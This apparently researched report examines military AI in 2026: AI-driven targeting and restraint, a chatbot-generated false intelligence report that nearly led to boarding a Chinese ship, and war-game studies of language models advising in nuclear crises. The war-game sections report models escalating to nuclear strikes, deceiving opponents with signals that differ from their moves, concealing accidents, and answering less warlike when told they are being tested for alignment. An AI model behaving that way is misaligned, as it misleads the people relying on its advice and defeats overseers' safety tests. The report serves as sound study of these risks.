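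In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for Congress to hold a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants and what part AI plays. On 16 September, witnesses at a hearing in Washington told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was very probably the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The commission listed five witnesses, including Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the people who run the system did not reply to the critics at the hearing.

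### When every strike is lawful

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are concerned about the effects of targeting software that makes no mistakes. The laws of war never require an armed force to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to find and strike everything they were allowed to. Shereshevsky argues that fast target production, such as the fifty targets a day in his example, removes the capacity limit. Destruction could then rise towards the legal maximum, especially in a war where the two sides hate each other and feel little other reason for restraint.

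Better information can spare civilians, and Shereshevsky accepts that AI may make it easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. At Minab, a correct record would have saved the school, while a slower campaign could still have hit it if it used the same bad record.

Whether precision outweighs speed depends on how much each one changes. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes a year that kill 500 civilians. If better information halves the deaths per strike, the same number of strikes kills 250 fewer people. But if the same software also leads commanders to carry out 3,000 strikes, the total rises to 750. Someone who tracked only civilian deaths per strike would see an improvement and miss the increase in total deaths.

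This calculation assumes that commanders strike more because they can. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". That fits the restraint argument, since it suggests that US forces hit most of what they had listed. But a country contains only so many military targets, so AI may bring strikes forward without adding many to the total. Commanders could then stop, or widen what they count as a target. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether bitter urban wars would be much less destructive without the software.

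Feldstein makes the related criticism that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months after the first day's strikes on a thousand targets, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A faster campaign might sometimes save lives by shortening a war, but this campaign is not evidence of that.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter rule of proportionality, the principle that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law could presume that strikes relying on decision-support software are illegal if civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky thinks it would be hard to define a high-value target and to stop the defending side from exploiting the rule by placing more of its forces among civilians. Applying the rule would also require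 establishing which strikes used the software. Maven was involved in almost every American strike on Iran, so the rule would cover nearly the whole campaign. In smaller operations, the Pentagon's answer about Iraq in 2024 suggests that proving the software was used could be difficult.

Shereshevsky's main examples are Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), another Israeli system used in Gaza, which proposes targets for air strikes. According to Common Dreams, an Israeli intelligence source said the Gospel had resulted in a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity ahead of quality. It is still disputed whether reviewers spent less than a minute on each Lavender target, but the restraint argument doesn't depend on the answer. Even if reviewers had checked every target carefully and found it lawful, there could still have been far more strikes than a slower process would have allowed.

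### Using AI away from the target list

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think public debate has focused too much on targeting. In their view, similar software could help with almost any military task that involves combining a lot of scattered data, judging a situation and acting on it. They work through two examples, neither of which exists yet as a finished system.

Maven has helped artillery units fire sooner and more often, so they will run out of shells quickly unless resupply speeds up too. Software could predict which units are about to run short and suggest to planners how to reach them.

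The other example is the cycle for planning military flights, which takes 72 hours because planners have to coordinate so many aircraft, crews and weapons. AI could shorten the process and reduce the staff it needs. In both cases the main obstacle is access to data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units design. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend making that data available first, then having operators and software engineers develop the tools together and try them in command centres during real operations.

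Ammunition supply looks like a good place for officers to learn when to trust such software, because planners get frequent, clear feedback on its errors. If it wrongly predicts that an artillery battery will run out of shells, the battery can report the error by radio the same day. Most of these errors waste fuel and time rather than kill civilians, although a battery that runs out of shells in a battle could lose soldiers. When the software is wrong about a target, people may learn of the mistake only after the strike, and only if somebody investigates.

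The two examples are more closely tied to targeting than the title *Beyond Targeting* suggests. A shortage of shells is one of the practical limits Shereshevsky and Shany have in mind, and faster resupply would ease it. The air-planning cycle also includes proposing targets and matching weapons to them. Some of its 72 hours are wasted on retyping and waiting, but an analyst also has those three days to notice that a building on the list has become a school. A commander who wanted to cut the cycle to 24 hours could keep that protection by requiring a fresh check of each target within the shorter schedule.

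## The false report about a Chinese ship

The Minab strike relied on false information from an old entry in a military database. In spring 2026, during the same war with Iran, a US military analyst circulated a false report, based on a chatbot's error, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to board the ship, but officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin.

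Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), relying on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air, according to passages of CNN's article reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the analyst's report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

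The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original cargo data came from, did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story ran as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor China's foreign ministry appears to have published its own account since, so almost everything public about the incident traces back to one news article. Several important facts are missing:

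- what the ship was carrying, and where it was going
- whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system
- what the analyst asked, and exactly what the chatbot answered
- whether anyone reviewed the report before it circulated
- how officials discovered the error

The last gap makes it hard to judge how well the human safeguards worked. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a ship, the military had a working check, though a very late one. If somebody happened to become suspicious, the next false report could get through. CNN's sources knew of similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), but they could only know of errors that somebody had caught.

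### From a question to a boarding party

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, began by giving the chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The simplest check at this point was to see whether the manifest itself named anything suspicious. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because asking what a material is for will probably get a different answer from asking whether it could be for a nuclear weapon.

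The chatbot then combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the answer as made up. CNN says the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material, which could also mean that it misread a source. If the chatbot invented the nuclear parts, an analyst checking the sources would have found no mention of them. If it misread a real entry, such as one for a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses, the analyst would have found the pump and might have needed an engineer to see the mistake.

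To write this up, the analyst went back to AI and had it draft a report in the usual intelligence format. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Officers tend to take an official layout as a sign that somebody has weighed the sources, although formatting adds no evidence. A second analyst should have opened those sources before the report went out. The Pentagon's principles require AI to be traceable and personnel to use appropriate judgment, but CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated content. Officials learned that AI had helped write the report only when they looked into the incident, so the report probably carried no clear label.

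Commanders treated the report as accurate and started planning a boarding. Planners check the weather, the fuel and the ship's position, but these checks don't test whether the report is right about the cargo. The preparations can even make the report seem more credible, because an officer who joins late and sees aircraft in the air may assume somebody has already confirmed it.

A useful rule would keep aircraft from leaving until a named person has compared the central claim with the original sources. There is usually time for this at sea, unlike in a missile-warning centre, where an officer has minutes. A cargo ship at 15 knots takes a day to cover 360 nautical miles, but this ship may have been close to port, and CNN did not report a deadline.

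### How a claim gains support in the retelling

News coverage of the incident shows how a claim can gain authority as it moves away from its source. The examples below come from Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, and Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

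| CNN's version | Retelling |
|---|---|
| Two sources described the boarding party | Ynet: four sources did |
| One of those two and another source described the planes | The Jerusalem Post: "the two other sources" did |
| One source called the report "entirely false" | Feng: CNN's "sources" did |
| Officials examined an analyst's report and found the error | The Jerusalem Post: an analyst found it |

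The first three changes each make a claim look better supported than it was. The last one credits the analyst who made the mistake with catching it. All are small slips in summarising, and nothing suggests that AI caused them.

A reader who found the story in all three outlets might count three sources, although all of them were repeating CNN. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. If three commands had each summarized the false cargo report, a fourth could have mistaken the summaries for confirmation. To avoid this, each summary has to name the claim's original source as well as the last office that repeated it.

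### Why a chatbot is harder to check than a detector

Engineers could test Northrop Grumman's missile-warning filter on recorded tracks, and an officer can ask how many real events it missed. But an analyst can ask a chatbot a question that nobody has tested it on. The chatbot's average score on other questions may be of very little help in judging its answer about a manifest combined with intercepted messages.

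A chatbot also writes just as fluently when its evidence is weak. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that such systems are "probabilistic in nature" and prone to fabrication, and compared them to a drunk friend who is useful for unconventional ideas. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model's errors may be harder to notice because they appear among many correct statements.

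A summary can reasonably combine sources. Maven also cross-references public and classified information, according to Defense One, and an analyst might write the same kind of summary by hand. The problem arises when a single sentence combines a public web page, an intercepted call and the model's own guess, and the reader cannot tell where each part came from.

Evidence on how often models invent facts in intelligence work is patchy. Seerist, a company that sells risk intelligence, tested five models on intelligence questions. It found no fabrication by the most consistent model in most rounds and praised another's depth on complex questions, but it still called fabrication a systematic problem. Seerist has a commercial interest in showing that clients need more than a chatbot, and its questions did not involve classified intercepts. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a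 lot, which is a concern because nobody has said which chatbot the analyst used.

Even if a chatbot rarely makes mistakes, most of its alarms can be false when real threats are rare. Suppose analysts ask it about 10,000 shipments, two of which contain parts for a nuclear weapon. It flags both, and wrongly flags one in every thousand innocent shipments. It is right 99.9% of the time, but it raises about 10 false alarms and 2 true ones, so an alarm has a one-in-six chance of being true.

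Alarming errors are also more likely to spread. If a chatbot mistakes a tractor part for a pump, the error probably stays in the analyst's notes, but if it mistakes the part for a piece of a bomb, the report reaches commanders within hours. The opposite mistake, calling a bomb part a tractor part, may go unnoticed because nobody writes a report about it.

### Poor analysts before AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the incident believable. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from or brief others on the uncertainty. With AI, she added, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see the sources.

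A 1993 case that involved no chatbot supports the first part of her argument. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. The dispute angered China but did not lead to fighting, so the claim that the 2026 report nearly started a war deserves some caution. Still, an armed boarding in a war zone would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

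The second part also has some support. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes a Princeton paper which found that talking to a popular chatbot affected people much as seeing evidence for their existing beliefs did, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". Researchers at Wharton found that people spent less and less time scrutinising a model's results, and relied on them even when they knew they were wrong. Neither finding is specific to intelligence analysts, who are trained to weigh sources. But an analyst who already suspected the Chinese ship could easily have taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

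AI may also mean that readers can no longer rely on polish as a sign of careful work. Writing a polished report once took hours, and a careless analyst's work often looked careless. Now anyone can produce a report in the standard format in a minute. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give leading models to three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. If polished reports multiply much faster than the people who check them, more false ones will get through even if each analyst is as careful as before.

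CNN's article doesn't show whether AI has made false reports more common, because it includes no count of them. A good model may well prevent errors that a tired analyst would have made, but prevented errors are never reported in the news.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the manifest plainly listed ordinary goods and the analyst believed the chatbot instead. It fits the commanders less well, because they had a report in the usual form, apparently from a colleague, and, as far as anyone has said, no evidence against it. They may not have known they were relying on a machine. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had been labelled as involving AI.

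### Using AI to attack the report

An intelligence unit could also assign someone to find the weakest important claim in a report and trace it to its source. That could be a second model, or a person using one. For the ship, the reviewer would start with the cargo, since the whole operation depended on it:

1. Find the sentence in the original source that identifies the material.
2. Check whether the source supports the claim, or only something vaguer.
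3. Ask an expert what else the material could be for.
4. Look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first.

Before the incident, CETaS (2024), a British research centre on technology and security, had stated that validating sources matters as much for AI as for traditional intelligence.

A British police case shows how well the first step can work. West Midlands Police wrote an intelligence report that supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. According to Commsrisk, the report described a match between Maccabi and West Ham on 9 November 2023 that never took place, and a government adviser pointed this out to a parliamentary committee. PC Gamer reports that the police told two hearings they had not used AI, then admitted that they had. If the denials were honest, the force's leaders did not know how their report had been written.

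The fictitious match came from Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft told Gizmodo that Copilot provides linked citations and encourages people to review them. The links evidently didn't help, since they work only if someone opens them, and readers of the final report may never have seen them. The match was easy to disprove because anyone could check its date and opponent against a public fixture list. Outsiders would find it much harder to test a claim based on secret intercepts, so the organisation has to check it internally.

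Software can do some of this tracing. A program like the one NORAD added in 1980 to check its outgoing messages could flag any sentence in an intelligence report that has no matching passage in the sources. It would be better at catching invented facts than misread ones, because a misread fact has a matching passage. The program would need access to the original documents, not just the first chatbot's summary of them.

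The evidence that a second model improves real intelligence reports is weaker. Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, recommends using AI as a "sparring partner" that argues the opposite case, but this is a practitioner's opinion, not a measured result. The Princeton finding suggests that the model's instructions matter, since a model that tends to agree with its user may agree that a report is sound. A model told to attack the report can produce plausible objections even if the report is true. A fair test would need to count both the false claims that reviewers caught and the true ones they wrongly withdrew.

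Suppose such a review removed 8 of the 10 false alarms in the shipping example and kept both true ones. Each remaining alarm would then have an even chance of being true, up from one in six. That would be a good reason to follow the ship and ask for an inspection at its next port, but still a poor basis for an armed boarding.

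## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

An analyst could have caught the chatbot's factual error in the report about a Chinese ship by reading the sources. Bad advice is much harder to spot when staff ask a language model what an adversary will do next or what their own side should do, because no document contains the answers. Researchers study this kind of advice with war games, in which players act as opposing governments and choose moves as a crisis develops. In most of the recent studies, language models play every role.

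### The first experiments, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at the start, and Rivera's team found no pattern that would predict the sudden jumps in escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear attacks were rare.

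In the same year, *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts playing through a fictional US-China crisis with models simulating the responses of similar teams. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario. According to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later said "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and added that nobody really knew why.

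### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer game for newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while Beta has a much larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time.

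The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. They saw only a verbal description of each one, and the software kept score using a number hidden from them.

| Type of move | Options | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, a ceasefire offer, a symbolic gesture |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
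| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear signals, threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | A nuclear test, a tactical strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | A strike on a homeland base, a threat to destroy cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

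Payne counts every move at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use. At least one side reached that level in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached 850, a threat against cities, in 76%. King's College London's press statement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for a much milder result, that both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons. The paper reports both results.

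| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The 95% figure is a share of games, and in a long game the two sides made 80 decisions between them. By Payne's count, models chose a move at 450 or above 28 times before the final turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 decisions, or 11%. The 95% figure also includes moves at 850 and 950, which are only threats, so slightly fewer than 20 games may have involved an actual nuclear strike.

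The bottom row of the table needs a correction too. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with one up to three rungs higher. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war, which is 1,000 on the scale. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and simulated accidents raised both to 1,000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for including the accidents in the totals for the models' behaviour. The accidents also affect how Payne judges the models' forecasts. In the game where GPT-5.2 chose 950, Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's move was a threat, though a far more extreme one than Gemini expected, and an accident turned it into an attack. Payne nonetheless treats Gemini's prediction as a disastrous misjudgment.

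Payne's findings about restraint don't depend on the accidents. No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Nuclear use seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after four of those 28 moves at 450 or above.

### The last turn of a resource race

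In one game between GPT-5.2 and Claude, the rules and the models' reasoning together led to a nuclear strike. The models played two states competing for rare-earth deposits. Under their instructions, mining permits would expire after turn 15, and whichever state held more territory then would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind when the last turn began.

1. **Assessment:** Claude noted that for five turns GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signalled, each time choosing a major conventional attack (80 on the hidden scale).
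2. **Forecast:** Claude predicted the same move again.
3. **Decision:** GPT-5.2 wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It acknowledged that nuclear use might bring retaliation, but added that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a tactical nuclear strike (450).
4. **Scoring:** The software gives territory to the side with the higher number, in proportion to the gap, and favours nuclear weapons used against conventional forces. If Claude also chose 80, the gap was 370 points. GPT-5.2 moved ahead and won.

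The retaliation that GPT-5.2 identified as a risk could not happen, because the game ended after turn 15. Under these rules, the strike carried no penalty and restraint meant certain defeat, so a human who wanted to win might well have done the same. The reasoning is still alarming as advice to a government, because it treated losing a mining concession as worse than starting a nuclear war. A competent human adviser would have challenged that premise.

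### Deadlines and stated reasons

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than the other models'. In open-ended games, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and its median peak on the ladder was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward). In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended matches against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

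Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one test and become dangerous when time is short. That matters when there is warning of a nuclear attack and leaders have only minutes to decide. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more extreme instructions, such as that survival required "decisive nuclear action" or that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner experiment would run each scenario twice, changing only the deadline.

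Payne reads the models' reasoning, which ran to about 780,000 words, as evidence of deliberate deception. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Claude's moves matched its public signals 84% of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder, but at higher levels 60% to 70% of its moves went beyond what it had signalled.

The game invited this behaviour by asking for a public signal and a private move as separate answers. It also required each model to assess its opponent's honesty. According to Payne's description, the opponent saw a signal only after both sides had moved. A false signal could therefore shape a model's reputation but not mislead anyone about the current turn.

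The models were less forthcoming about accidents. When a model's move went further than intended, the software privately notified the model and prompted it to consider telling the other side. None ever did so explicitly, and their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, an adviser who never suggests admitting a mistake would omit one of the most useful messages a leader can send.

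Staff also couldn't rely on a model's written reasons to predict its recommendations. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how its restraint was losing the game and then chose restraint again.

### How much the answers vary

Later studies have tested GPT-5.2 and other models on simpler tasks, with very different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

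In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. GPT-5.2 launched a strike almost every time, even when it was guaranteed to win without one.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
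| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move, launching always wins | 93% to 100% of runs |

These percentages measure different things, but their range is too wide to call GPT-5.2 simply cautious or aggressive. Question setup matters at least as much as the choice of model.

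Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see that the answer might change. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it was also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

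The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

Other changes affected the advice when they should not have. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. Each figure is based on only 30 runs, but the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

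Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and the average was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. A defence ministry that announced its safety test in the prompt could therefore approve a model that gives more warlike advice in ordinary use than it did in the test.

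This sensitivity also makes the advice easy to adjust. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 game with one small model. When they asked it to think about de-escalation before moving, its average escalation score fell by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so a lower score doesn't show that the advice improved. An officer who wanted support for an attack could presumably push the answers toward escalation, perhaps without meaning to.

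*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students who had the same briefings and choices in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. In the first round, they picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choice among three to six options would produce. Low agreement doesn't mean the models chose worse, since another group of students might also have chosen differently.

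### How much the rules explain

The models' refusal to concede was partly a sensible response to the game. Payne's scoring rewarded the more forceful move, so a concession normally meant losing ground. When Claude played a copy of itself, the side that was close to defeat on turn 5 won on turn 7 by threatening its opponent's cities while the opponent threatened only military forces.

The models were also playing assigned roles, and their instructions described Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how much the models would have escalated if they had been assigned calmer characters.

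Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models can teach us about models but very little about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. They find the models' escalation unsurprising, because the classic books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a war. They add that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and that human war games seem to overstate it too.

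The studies by Payne, Jensen's team and Touchent's team had no human players, which is a serious problem for the claim that the models are unusually aggressive. Without people playing under the same rules, nobody can say whether humans would also reach the nuclear level in 95% of games.

The explanation based on training texts is plausible but unproven. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own war game with AI players and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of the escalation is unknown. Training on human ratings of a model's answers may reduce escalation. Panda and Reddie say that Payne blames this training for the escalation, but his paper suggests that it made GPT-5.2 more restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint. In the 2024 experiments, the model that escalated most was the only one without such training.

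These objections weaken the claim that language models have a built-in tendency to favor nuclear war. They are less reassuring about using models as advisers, because a real request for advice can also slant how the situation is described. A planner in a losing war could easily present it as a last chance with a deadline, much as Payne's scenarios did. The evidence suggests that a model may accept that description and look for a way to win instead of evaluating whether the goal justifies a nuclear strike.

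### When a person makes the decision

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises the more practical objection that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow its advice blindly. On this view, research on chatbots that launch missiles distracts from more likely dangers, such as arms races and faster weapons.

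Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but he told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Models could therefore affect nuclear decisions even when people make them. Suppose a leader deciding alone would threaten nuclear force in 5% of severe crises, but adopts a model's recommendation in a third of them. If the model recommends a nuclear option 8% of the time, the lowest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, the leader would choose one in 6% of crises (⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 8%). With a model at the highest rate, 23%, the leader would do so in 11% of crises, so the choice of model would nearly double the risk.

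The leader in this example rejects or ignores the model's advice most of the time. But in the small experiment modelled on Petrov's night, some people followed such advice even when it contradicted the evidence in front of them.

A model can also influence a decision by leaving something out. If staff ask for five options and the model never includes a concession, the leader may not think of one, and approving or rejecting the listed options won't add it. Payne's results make this a reasonable worry, though his models chose their own moves rather than drafting options for someone else. A simple safeguard would be to require at least one option that accepts a loss.

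### Using models to explore escalation

Robert Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear weapons but wants planners to use it. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a model that contains profiles of Chinese leaders, their likely aims and the current positions of both sides' forces. Planners could ask how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. In his example, the model answers:

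- a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan
- a 20% chance of no response
- a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam
- a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii

Commanders would treat a model's list of possible responses as one input among several. The list could be valuable because a tired staff might settle on the most likely response and never discuss the others. A model can also work through hundreds of variations overnight, while a war game with senior officers takes months to prepare.

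The percentages are harder to defend. If a model chooses a nuclear strike on Guam in 10 of 100 runs, the 10% measures how much the model's answers vary. The real chance that China's leaders would order one may be far higher or lower. Another model, or the same one with a reworded prompt, might choose the strike in 3% or 25% of runs, and planners would have no record of similar wars to check which figure was closer to the real chance.

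Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary better than humans can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. Researchers could test part of this on crises without nuclear weapons by recording forecasts from models and experts before the outcome is known. In Payne's games, the models' forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 51% to 66% of the time, but were at least 200 points too low in 6% to 11% of cases. A planner would most need warning of those large jumps. The opponents were also other models, so even perfect forecasts wouldn't show that a model can predict Chinese leaders.

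Panda and Reddie prefer to keep people as the players and use models in supporting roles. A model could write background material for a war game, help players think through an adversary's likely responses, or search the transcripts afterwards for moments when players' reasons didn't match their actions. These uses don't depend on precise probabilities, and a person can easily discard a poor suggestion.

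A model can also play the adversary. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could imitate a state credibly. They did not evaluate the attachés' decisions, so the game can't show whether playing against the AI improved their judgment.

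### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given some human crisis teams a language model's advice and compared their decisions with those of similar teams without it. Among the nearest experiments, the one modelled on Petrov's night showed individuals advice that a researcher had written in advance. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised crisis games from 2023 with experienced national security professionals, which varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, not whether they had AI advice themselves. Jensen and colleagues list studies of people working with models as future research, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for governments to fund war games of this kind.

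A useful experiment would randomly assign teams to work with a model, a human expert or no adviser. The teams would play against other human teams, so researchers could compare each team's forecasts with what its opponents did. Some scenarios should call for firmness and others for backing down. Otherwise, a model that always recommended the same thing could appear to give good advice. Researchers would also need to plant a few bad recommendations to see whether the teams caught them.

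The advice would count as improving judgment if teams that used a model predicted their opponents' actions more accurately and made fewer bad decisions in both kinds of scenario. A longer list of options or greater confidence wouldn't be enough to show improvement.

Such an experiment would need many players. Suppose teams without advice make a serious mistake in 45% of games, and good advice would cut this to 30%. Researchers would need about 163 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With four people per team, that is about 1,300 players, more than ten times the number of experts in the 2024 comparison. Researchers would need fewer players if each team played several scenarios, and military staff colleges could collect the data over several years from exercises they already run.

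## Rules and proposals for human control

No experiment has yet shown whether a language model's advice helps a crisis team make better decisions, but governments have already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the order to fire. They are much less clear about the software and staff a leader relies on to know whether an attack is coming.

### What states have promised

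France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise of human control in July 2022, in a joint paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The US-China statement came out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024. Lin, and Saltini and Pan (2024) in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, quote the operative words of these and related texts.

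| Statement | Operative words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision, its execution and any information that counts as critical |
| UK defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control by political leaders |
| US and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone |
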